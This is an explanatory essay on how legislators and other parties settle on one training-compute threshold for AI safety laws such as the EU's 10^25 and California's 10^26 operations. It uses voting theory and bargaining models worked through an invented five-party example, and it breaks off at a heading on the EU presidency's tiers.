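# How multi-party bodies set a single numerical threshold for AI safety regulation

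## What a numerical threshold does and who is covered by it

Several laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) apply in full only above a numerical threshold. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations used to train a model, and California's is ten times as high, at 10^26. A company above the threshold must assess its model's severe risks and report on them, while a company below it is exempt from most or all of those duties. The parties that shape such a law (legislators, governments, the companies themselves, campaign groups) rarely want the same number, but the law can set only one. Voting and bargaining determine which number is chosen and whose preference it is closest to. The parties' reasons for disagreeing depend on what the number measures and who bears the consequences if it is set too high or too low.

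*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. American law has many such thresholds. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. The exact value is always somewhat arbitrary. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, compare it to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66. Risk rises gradually, but scrutiny increases all at once at the threshold, so no measurement can show that one value is right and a slightly different one is wrong, which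 leaves room to bargain over the number.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The definition in the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Engineers also use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

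A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model from two figures. One is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

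training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and about 38% of the Californian threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would reach the European threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion.

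The formula gives only a rough estimate. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the active parameters for these models. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. The European text refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training, which on its face includes that stage, so the formula can give a lower figure than the one that counts in law.

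### Compute, capability and developer tests

A compute threshold is one of three kinds of cutoff that recur in AI rules. The second, a capability threshold, depends on what the model can do, for instance its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The nearest equivalent in consumer law is the American limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory checks by testing the product itself. The third, a developer test, depends on the company's revenue, research spending or number of employees. Bommasani and colleagues also describe cutoffs based on impact, such as the 45 million monthly users above which the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on an online platform, but most of the disputed numbers for frontier AI have been of the other three kinds.

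A capability threshold seems the natural choice when the concern is what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how analysts could set one for misuse. They would define a set of scenarios, such as a cyberattack, estimate the harm that would occur without AI and the harm that AI adds, and then look for benchmark scores that track the added harm. But a developer learns the score only once the model exists, which is too late for any duty about how to train it, and experts still disagree about which tests are reliable.

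Compute has neither problem, at least in principle. *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes the main training run as a one-shot decision in which the team commits to a number of parameters and tokens before it begins. The developer can therefore calculate the total compute in advance and prepare for the duties. Compute is also cheap to measure, reasonably standard methods exist, and the data centre's operator may be able to check the result. Such checks remain largely theoretical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on figures reported by the companies themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical check.

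Developer tests are easy to verify from company accounts but provide little information about the model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic developer tests. A headcount rule could miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which are small by headcount, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built influential models with a small organisation. It could also cover a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out. Legislators have tended to use the developer test as a second condition alongside compute, to spare smaller firms the heaviest duties.

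### Why compute is a weakening proxy

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for the harm they want to prevent. This made sense because for years the models trained with the most compute were also the most capable. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. Which models count as the most advanced changes over time, but the threshold is fixed. Two trends, working in opposite directions, make the models above it differ from the most advanced ones.

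The first is growth in compute. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold, as from 10^25 to 10^26, in about twenty months. A model at the frontier when a legislature sets its threshold can therefore be unremarkable two years later and still carry the full duties.

The second trend is efficiency. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, and distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, can transfer strong abilities with a fraction of the compute. Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass, and perhaps only 10^24 when it makes repeated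 attempts. The paper gives no measurements for these figures, so they are better read as an illustration than as a conversion rate. The law has a gap here, because the paper found that none of the compute thresholds it surveyed attaches any duty to compute used to run a model.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is firmer. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on the group's index of model capability began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*,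 a Chinese news report on the article, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A cutoff based only on the first stage of training would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

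This counts more against the six-times formula than against compute thresholds in general, because a cumulative total includes the operations used in reinforcement learning. But cumulative totals can also mislead. According to the same report, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations.

In April 2025, Weil and colleagues defended training compute as a measure, arguing that among models that use the same amount of computing to run, those with more training compute still tend to perform better. Their position is similar to that of Bommasani and colleagues, with compute as a first filter and closer examination, such as capability tests, for the models it catches. Because only those models are examined, the second stage can release a harmless model but cannot catch a dangerous one that the filter missed, which is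 a reason to set the threshold low.

### Automatic duties and rebuttable presumptions

The importance of the number also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. In California, training above 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a "frontier model", and the duties apply regardless of what the model can do. In the version of the AI Act on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider can contest this by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It then considers a longer list of criteria,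 including the number of parameters, the data set and the number of business users.

Treating the threshold as a presumption somewhat lowers the stakes of choosing the number, because a provider can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the regulator can bring in a model below it. The number still determines who has the burden of proof. The provider has to produce the evidence, while the regulator has to find the unlisted model and build a case. A small company or an understaffed regulator may not have the resources to do so.

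The table below shows the cutoffs for four jurisdictions or agencies as of 4 December 2026. The American figures follow *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, and, for New York's compute cutoff, *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

| Rule | Cutoff | Effect of crossing it | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk, open to rebuttal | August 2025 |
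| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10^23 operations | Investor must notify the Treasury of certain transactions | January 2025 |
| Same rule, higher tier | 10^25 operations (10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Ban on certain transactions | January 2025 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and transparency duties; more of them above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
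| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties | January 2027 |

The Treasury rule concerns national security and investors, not the duties of AI developers, but it shows that thresholds other than 10^25 and 10^26 are possible.

### Two errors and who pays for them

Any cutoff will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Raising the number reduces the first error and increases the second. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that different stakeholders will tolerate the two errors to different degrees, which is unsurprising because different people bear the consequences of each.

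When a threshold covers a harmless model, the burden falls first on the developer, in staff time, legal advice and perhaps a later release. Its customers may face higher prices or lose out on a product that is never released, and the regulator diverts attention that it needed elsewhere. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a developer might stop training just below the threshold, and so release a model that is more error-prone than it needed to be. The harm from missing a dangerous model falls mostly on outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, who are unlikely to have a say in setting the number. The developer is affected only through lawsuits or lost reputation. Companies' interests also differ. A firm whose models exceed every number under discussion will carry the duties whichever is chosen, and it may like a low number that binds its smaller rivals as well.

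A party can calculate its preferred threshold by comparing the harms of the two possible errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to release a model after safety testing. If L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, release is justified only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. The same reasoning applies to legal coverage, where L is the harm from missing a dangerous model divided by the harm from burdening a harmless one. A party should want a model covered once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(L + 1).

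Suppose, with invented figures, that all parties agree a model at 10^25 operations has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that the chance rises in proportion to compute. A campaign group that considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a needless burden wants to cover models with at least about a 1% chance of being dangerous, which puts its threshold at 5 × 10^24 operations. A legislator who considers a missed danger 9 times as bad wants coverage to start at 10%, or 5 × 10^25 operations. A company that considers it 3 times as bad wants coverage to start at 25%, or 1.25 × 10^26. These are the parties' ideal points, meaning the threshold each would choose if it decided alone. The highest is 25 times the lowest, even though the parties agree about the technology.

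Real parties also disagree about the technology. Someone who thinks efficient algorithms have made models at 10^25 much riskier than 2% will want a lower number at the same cost ratio. Testing could narrow that gap in principle, but the number of tests needed rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* estimates that a regulator with a ratio of 100 who starts from even odds would need at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm would occur once in 100 tries, and more than 92,000 if it would occur once in 10,000. Few legislatures will have evidence of that quality when they vote, so the parties' ideal points will still be far apart. In the example, each party also considers a number worse the further it lies from its ideal point in either direction. The standard models of voting over a single number depend on this property.

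## Voting and bargaining models for choosing one number

Economists call preferences like these single-peaked because they weaken on either side of an ideal point. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of voting theory, gives tax rates and thermostat settings as typical cases. A politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% would be unlikely to prefer 70% to 40%. The definition restricts only how a party ranks numbers on the same side of its ideal point. A party whose ideal point is 10^25 must prefer 10^26 to 10^27, but it may rank 10^24 above or below either of them.

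One invented example can illustrate all the main models. Five parties have to agree on a compute threshold. A campaign group wants 10^24 operations, two legislators each want 10^25, a ministry wants 10^26 and a large developer wants 10^28. It is simpler to write only the exponents: 24, 25, 25, 26 and 28.

### Medians, means and the choice of scale

The median is the middle value when the parties' preferred exponents are put in order, which here is 25. The mean of the exponents is 25.6, or about 4 × 10^25 operations. But laws state thresholds in operations, and the mean of the five raw figures is about 2 × 10^27 operations, an exponent of 27.3, which is about 50 times higher.

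The difference arises because a mean depends on the size of the gaps between the values, and the gaps depend on the scale. In raw operations, the developer's figure is 10,000 times the campaign group's and makes up almost 99% of the total, so the mean is roughly a fifth of the developer's figure, almost regardless of what the other four parties want. In exponents, the developer's figure is only four higher than the campaign group's, so all five parties noticeably affect the mean. The median depends only on the order of the parties, which is the same on both scales, so it stays at 10^25. It would also stay there if the parties measured models by training cost, as long as more operations always cost more.

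Negotiators can average proposed compute thresholds as raw operations or as exponents, and neither scale is neutral. Exponents suit a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, as training compute has done, while raw operations are closer to what a developer pays for in chips and electricity. Two negotiators who split the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would get 5.5 × 10^25 by averaging the raw figures and about 3.2 × 10^25 by averaging the exponents. A party that wants a high threshold therefore gains from averaging the raw figures, and it can present this as ordinary arithmetic.

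### Majority voting

The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why a committee that decides by majority should choose the median of its members' preferred numbers. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the median beats every other number in head-to-head votes.

If someone proposes 26 instead of 25, the campaign group and both legislators prefer 25, so the proposal loses by three votes to two. Any other number above 25 loses to the same three parties. If someone proposes 24, the legislators, the ministry and the developer all prefer 25, and the proposal loses by four to one. An option that beats every alternative in a one-on-one vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the 18th century that a voting rule should choose such an option whenever one exists. The statistician Francis Galton (1907) made a related point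 about committees, writing that the median is the only possible verdict because "every other estimate is condemned in advance" by a majority.

The size of a party's disagreement has no effect on this result. If the developer wanted 35 instead of 28, the median would still be 25. This protects the majority from one extreme party, but it also lets a majority with a mild preference outvote a minority with a great deal at stake.

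With an even number of parties, there may be no single winner. If one of the two legislators drops out, the remaining ideal points are 24, 25, 26 and 28, and every number from 25 to 26 is unbeaten. Vlek (2009) notes in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the 1948 paper, that a chair must then decide between the two middle positions. For a compute threshold, these positions differ by a factor of ten in compute.

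Black's theorem also does not apply if preferences have a valley, meaning that a party dislikes a middle number more than the numbers on both sides of it. A developer that is larger than its rivals might have such preferences about an AI threshold. It might like 28 best because that covers nobody, 24 second because that burdens its rivals too, and 26 least because that binds only this developer. If it votes with a campaign group that prefers 24 to 26 to 28, and a ministry that prefers 26 to 28 to 24, then 24 beats 26, 26 beats 28 and 28 beats 24, each by two votes to one. Since every number loses to another, the result of majority voting depends on the order of the votes.

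### Exaggeration and Moulin's theorem

Black assumed that committee members vote according to their real preferences, but a party asked for its ideal point may do better by misstating it. If the five parties use the mean of the exponents and the campaign group reports 21 instead of 24, the mean falls from 25.6 to 25.0, closer to the group's ideal point. Under the median, the same false report changes nothing, because the campaign group was already below the median. The group could move the median only by reporting a number above 25, which could only push the threshold further from its ideal point. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the ministry and the developer, and the legislators already have what they want.

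Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules have this protection. He considered rules that ask each party only for its ideal point and treat all parties alike. He also required the rules to be efficient, so that they never choose a number when another would suit some parties better and none worse. Finally, he required them to be strategy-proof, meaning that no party can gain by misreporting its ideal point. Moulin proved that every such rule takes the median of the parties' reports together with some fixed ballots, and that there are fewer fixed ballots than parties. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates the theorem with exactly n − 1 fixed ballots for n parties:

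threshold = median of (p₁, …, pₙ, k₁, …, kₙ₋₁)

Here each p is a party's reported ideal point, and each k is a number written into the rule in advance. These fixed ballots are commonly called "phantom voters", the term Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) use in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*.

The five parties in the example would have four phantom voters. If two are at the bottom of the permitted range and two at the top, they cancel out and the rule is the ordinary median. With all four at the bottom, the threshold is always the lowest ideal point, which is 24 here, so the most cautious party decides. With all four at 26, the threshold is 26 unless all five parties are on the same side of it. The theorem therefore leaves a body room to favour caution or an existing number without giving any party a reason to lie.

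The theorem depends on single-peaked preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if parties can rank three or more options in any order, the only strategy-proof rules under which every option can win are dictatorships. A narrower assumption than single-peakedness allows a few more rules. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, studied parties that care only about distance from their ideal number, so that a party whose ideal is 25 is indifferent between 24 and 26. They found that some rules with sudden jumps are then also strategy-proof.

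#### What happens when everyone exaggerates

The campaign group is unlikely to be the only party that exaggerates under a mean. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for stable outcomes, in which no party can gain by changing its report alone. They proved that if all the ideal points differ, all parties but at most one give the most extreme report the rule allows in such an outcome. If one party doesn't, the mean equals its ideal point.

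Suppose the five parties may report any exponent from 21 to 30. The campaign group reports 21, and the ministry and the developer both report 30. The two legislators both want a threshold of 25, and they can bring the mean there by, for example, each reporting 22. Now suppose reports must be from 24 to 30. The campaign group and the legislators all report 24, the developer reports 30 and the ministry reports 28, which gives a mean of 26. The ministry now gets the threshold it wants and the legislators don't, although nobody's preferences have changed. When the threshold is the mean of the reports, whoever sets the limits on reports therefore has a large influence on it.

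A rule can drop the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest, as figure-skating scoring does. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) showed in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* that parties still report extreme values in equilibrium unless the rule discards everything except the middle report. The more reports it discards, the closer the outcome comes to the median ideal point. Outcomes in laboratory experiments broadly matched this prediction.

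There are still reasons to use a mean. Li and colleagues point out that it is the better estimator under some common statistical assumptions, that it gives outliers some say, and that the public would find phantom voters hard to accept. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, studied committees whose members each hold private information relevant to the others. He found that the average can serve the group better than the median if the designer chooses well which reports to permit. Averaging may also help minorities. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, count a minority as protected if switching from majority voting to averaging brings the outcome closer to the minority's median ideal point. In the example with reports from 24 to 30, averaging moves the threshold from 25 to 26, towards the ministry and the developer, though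 protecting that particular minority may or may not be desirable.

### Weighted votes

So far, each party has counted equally, but a body can give its members different weights. The relevant middle is then the weighted median, the number with no more than half of the total weight below it and no more than half above it. The table below applies two invented sets of weights to the five parties. The first is 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 per cent, in proportion to the parties' resources. The second gives most weight to the parties that represent people exposed to harm.

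| Party | Ideal exponent | Equal weights | Weighted by resources | Weighted by exposure to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 24 | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| First legislator | 25 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Second legislator | 25 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Ministry | 26 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Developer | 28 | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| **Weighted median** | | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| **Weighted mean** | | 25.6 | 26.45 | 24.85 |

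With the resource weights, the weighted median is 26, because 30% of the weight lies below the ministry and 40% above it. The result is the ministry's preferred number, even though the developer has the largest share. If the developer's share rose from 40% to 49%, with the others shrinking in proportion, the result would still be 26. Just above 50%, it would jump to 28, and the other four parties would have no influence. A weighted mean would rise slightly with each percentage point added to the developer's share.

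Weighted medians are still strategy-proof, and they belong to a wider family of rules in which it matters who the voters are as well as how many there are. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes these rules in terms of groups. For a weighted median, any group with at least half of the weight can hold the threshold down to the highest ideal point among its members, and the rule chooses the lowest number that any such group can secure. Under the resource weights, the campaign group and the legislators have only 30% between them, so they need the ministry, which brings the group to 60% but will not go below 26. Weighted medians protect only against lying about ideal points, so a party may still exaggerate its resources or its exposure if these determine its weight.

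#### Arguments for each kind of weight

The main argument for weighting by resources is that a rule is more likely to last if it reflects the wishes of companies or countries with large resources, since they can often ignore or obstruct rules they reject. Proposals to weight countries' votes by national computing power rest on similar reasoning. Another argument is that the developer in the example would bear most of the cost of compliance. The objection is that weighting by resources gives the regulated party the most influence over whether regulation applies to it. Its weight would also tend to grow as its models grow, which is when outsiders have the most reason to want a limit.

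Weighting by capability, meaning the expertise to build and evaluate advanced models, has a firmer basis in theory, at least for questions of fact. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, both answers are equally likely at the outset, and the parties share a goal and judge independently. The group is then most likely to be right when each party's weight is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the party's chance of judging correctly. Under this rule, an expert who is right 90% of the time should have more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time.

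However, a threshold is only partly a question of fact, because it also depends on how much unnecessary regulation the parties would accept to avoid missing a dangerous model. Expertise in machine learning does not qualify people to make that judgement. It would make more sense to ask the experts how likely models of each size are to cause severe harm, and to let a body with different voting weights decide how much risk is acceptable. Many of the experts also work for developers, so their judgements are neither independent nor disinterested.

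The argument for weighting votes by exposure to harm is that people should have a say in proportion to how much a decision may hurt them. Most victims of a missed danger are outsiders who would otherwise have little influence. But exposure is hard to measure, because nobody can say in advance who would suffer from a cyberattack or a pandemic. If everyone is similarly exposed, everyone gets roughly equal weight. Developers will argue that they are exposed too, since an unnecessary duty costs them money. A body that accepts this argument has to compare financial losses with injuries and deaths before it can calculate any weights.

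Equal weights avoid these measurements, and no party has to accept that it matters less than another. But someone must decide who counts as a party. If the developer set up two trade associations that each had a vote and also wanted 28, there would be seven ideal points and the median would rise from 25 to 26. Weights based on resources are less vulnerable to this, because dividing a company into three does not triple its assets. Equal votes for countries and equal votes for people are also very different rules, though supporters of both can appeal to equality.

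### Who proposes, and what happens without agreement

Black's model takes the proposals as given ("We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions", quoted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). In practice, one party, called the agenda setter, makes the proposal, and the others may be able only to accept or reject it. The outcome if the proposal fails is called the fallback, which may be no law at all or a number already in force.

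Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled yes-or-no votes on public spending, using the example of an Oregon school district where officials proposed a budget and residents voted on it. If the residents rejected the proposal, spending fell to an amount fixed by an old formula. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the officials wanted the largest budget they could get. The residents could not choose the median voter's favourite budget because the officials did not offer it, so the officials could propose the largest budget that voters would prefer to the fallback. As long as the fallback was below the median voter's ideal budget, a lower fallback led to a budget that was at least as high, and often higher, because voters would accept more spending to avoid the fallback.

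The five-party example works in the same way if each party accepts any number that is at least as close to its ideal point as the fallback is. If the fallback is no law, it can be treated as a threshold at exponent 30, which is too high to cover any model. The campaign group proposes 24, and the proposal needs four of the five votes to pass. The legislators are five steps from no law and one step from 24, so they accept. The ministry is four steps from no law and two steps from 24, so it also accepts. The developer votes against, but the proposal passes and the threshold becomes 24, the lowest of the five ideal points.

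If all five parties have to agree, the campaign group needs the developer's vote. The developer is two steps away from having no law, so it accepts nothing below 26, which becomes the threshold. Changing the decision rule, meaning the set of parties whose consent is enough, raises the threshold by a factor of 100 in this case.

Who sets the agenda matters as much. If the developer did, it would propose 28. The other parties all want numbers closer to 28 than to 30, so they would accept, even though each wants a much lower number. This assumes that they cannot amend the text. If any party could propose a rival number and a simple majority decided, one of the legislators would propose 25 and Black's result would apply again.

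Now suppose the law already sets the threshold at 26. The campaign group and both legislators want a lower number, but a proposal needs four of the five votes and the ministry is content with 26, so the threshold stays there. Under the same four-fifths rule, the campaign group got 24 when there was no law. The next table shows the outcome for four fallbacks and three decision rules, with the campaign group always making the proposal.

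| Fallback | Three of five must agree | Four of five must agree | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law (30) | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| 28 | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| 27 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| 26 | 24 | 26 | 26 |

In the unanimity column, starting with a law that sets the threshold at 28 leads to a higher final number than starting with no law. With no law, the developer is two steps from its ideal point and will make concessions to get something better. With the threshold at 28, the developer has what it wants and can veto any change. This is the reverse case of the result that Romer and Rosenthal found for budgets. A party that fears strict regulation may therefore benefit from supporting a lenient law early, provided that later changes need its consent. Under a simple majority, this tactic fails in every row of the table.

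Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market* describes and then questions the common view that unanimity is the ideal way to decide, and that majority voting is second best because groups so rarely agree. If a threshold needs to change as technology advances, unanimity also lets whoever benefits from the current number veto the change.

Researchers disagree about how much power an agenda setter has. In votes with several rounds, parties can vote against their immediate preference to get a better final result. Many theorists argue that such strategic voting greatly weakens the agenda setter. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that this theory considers only one special type of agenda, and that the setter has more influence under the wider range of procedures found in the US Congress, even when everyone votes strategically.

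The calculations in the table also depend on measuring distance in exponents. If the developer measured distance in raw operations, 10^24 would be about 10^28 operations from its ideal point and 10^30 would be almost 100 times as far, so it would accept 10^24 even under unanimity. The choice of scale therefore affects an agenda setter's power, though it doesn't change the median.

### Bargaining between two parties

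Some thresholds result from negotiation between two sides, each of which can refuse to sign. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard model for this. He assumed that the two parties are equally skilled bargainers and know each other's preferences in full. He then listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- No other agreement would be better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
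- Ruling out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference to the result.

Nash also required that the agreement stay the same when the units for measuring a party's satisfaction change, since those units are arbitrary. The only solution that meets all of these requirements is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains in satisfaction compared with having no agreement.

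Suppose the campaign group, at 24, negotiates with the developer, at 28. If the threshold is x, the campaign group's payoff is 28 − x and the developer's is x − 24, so each loses one unit for every step away from its ideal point. If both get zero without an agreement, they maximise:

(28 − x) × (x − 24)

This product is zero at 24 and at 28 and reaches its peak halfway between them, so the threshold is 26.

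If the developer could get 2 units without an agreement, for example by moving its training to a country without a threshold, its gain from an agreement is only x − 26, and the product becomes (28 − x) × (x − 26). This product peaks halfway between 26 and 28, so the threshold rises to 27. The threshold rises even if the developer never moves, as long as both sides know it could.

Later economists dropped the assumption of equal skill and gave each party a bargaining weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each gain is raised to the power of that party's weight before the gains are multiplied. If the developer's weight is 0.75 and neither side has an alternative, the parties maximise:

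(28 − x)^0.25 × (x − 24)^0.75

With payoffs like these, each party receives a share of the total gain equal to its weight. The ideal points are four steps apart and the developer gets three of those steps, so the threshold is again 27.

Someone who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the developer had a good fallback or a high bargaining weight. If the developer's fallback is worth d and its weight is w, the threshold is 24 + d + w × (4 − d), and many combinations of d and w give the same threshold. For example, a fallback worth 1 and a weight of two-thirds also give 27.

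To separate the two explanations, an analyst has to observe what happens when the fallback changes. If other countries adopted thresholds, for example, the developer could no longer escape by moving. A new negotiation would then lead to 26 if the developer's advantage had come from its fallback, or stay at 27 if it had come from bargaining weight. Direct evidence about the parties' alternatives, such as internal documents, would also help. Without such evidence, "bargaining weight" may become a name for whatever the analyst cannot explain, including patience, skill, public support or a good relationship with the minister.

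*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different but also reasonable set of four conditions and reaches a solution in which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the simple example, this also gives 26. But suppose the developer gains nothing from a threshold above 26, because it has no plans to train larger models. Its largest possible gain is now 2, while the campaign group's is still 4. Nash's solution remains at 26, which gives the developer its full gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky's falls to about 25.3, where each side gets two-thirds of its largest possible gain. Both answers are defensible, and they reflect different views of how a party's largest possible gain should affect what it gets.

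The choice of scale also affects the bargaining outcome. If payoffs were proportional to raw operations, two equal parties would agree on a threshold of about 5 × 10^27, or an exponent of 27.7. This is higher than the threshold the developer obtained with either of its advantages when payoffs were measured in exponents.

### What the models leave out

All of these models treat the threshold as the only issue, but a real law has many clauses. A party can give way on the number in exchange for a later start date, lower fines or protection from lawsuits. Romer and Rosenthal state that they leave out vote trading and coalition formation, though they do not consider them unimportant. In the case where all five parties must agree and there is no law, the developer accepts nothing below 26. If the campaign group offers to remove a penalty clause, and the removal is worth two steps of the threshold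 to the developer, the developer will accept 24. Someone who looked only at the number would conclude that the developer had lost, although it did no worse than it would have with a threshold of 26 and the penalty clause.

Black's result does not hold after this change either. With two or more issues, there may be no package that beats all others by a simple majority. But Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) found in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions on how preferences are distributed, no alternative can win 64% of the votes against the package that the mean voter likes best. A two-thirds requirement would make that package stable under those conditions, but there is little reason to expect the preferences of five parties to meet them.

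The agenda-setting and bargaining models also assume that the parties know each other's ideal points. Suppose that under unanimity, the campaign group is unsure whether the developer's ideal point is 27 or 28. A developer at 27 is three steps from no law and would accept 24, while a developer at 28 would reject anything below 26. The campaign group can propose 26, which is sure to pass and is two steps from its own ideal point, or it can propose 24 and risk no law, which is six steps away. If it only wants to minimize its average distance from the outcome, it should propose 24 whenever it thinks the chance of facing a developer at 28 is less than one in three. Some negotiations will then fail even though there was a number that everyone would have accepted. The developer also has a reason to claim that its ideal point is 28 when it is 27.

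Parties may also hide what they know about the technology. A developer that has tested its own model knows more about the dangers than a legislator does. In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen modelled committees whose members hold separate pieces of evidence and want different decisions. Pooling the evidence would improve the decision, but each member has a reason to exaggerate. Voting limits the exaggeration by reducing detailed evidence to a simple choice, but this loses some of the information. Moulin's theorem protects only against lies about what a party wants, so it does not prevent lies about the facts that other parties need to decide what they want.

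Finally, the median depends on who takes part. If the campaign group and one of the legislators cannot attend, the remaining ideal points are 25, 26 and 28, and the median rises from 25 to 26. The problem becomes worse if attending is a burden and parties stay away when their presence would not change the result. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) analyses this case with a rule that resolves ties in favour of the lower number. In the only stable outcome, the party with the lowest ideal point attends alone and decides the result. In the five-party example, the campaign group would set the threshold at 24. If ties went to the higher number, the developer would set it at 28.

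The paper's remedy is to pass each absent party's vote to the participant with the closest position. The outcome is then the participant's ideal point closest to the full group's median, even if only one party attends. For AI thresholds, someone would have to know where the absent parties stand. Most people who would suffer from a dangerous model that the threshold missed have never stated a preferred number of operations, so any proxy would have to guess it.

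## The European Union: 10^25 operations

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations came out of negotiations among three institutions. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then adopt the same text. They usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. National governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the one holding it negotiates on behalf of the others. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023, when negotiators added the threshold to the law.

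The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and contained no compute threshold. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because the model behind it has no single use. Parliament responded in June 2023 with duties for the providers of every "foundation model", a large model on which companies can build many different products. Its amendments would have required providers to register such a model in an EU database before releasing it, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* explains. Parliament's position covered every foundation model, so it amounted to the lowest possible threshold. The member states' position, adopted in December 2022, covered only general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses.

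### The presidency's tiers

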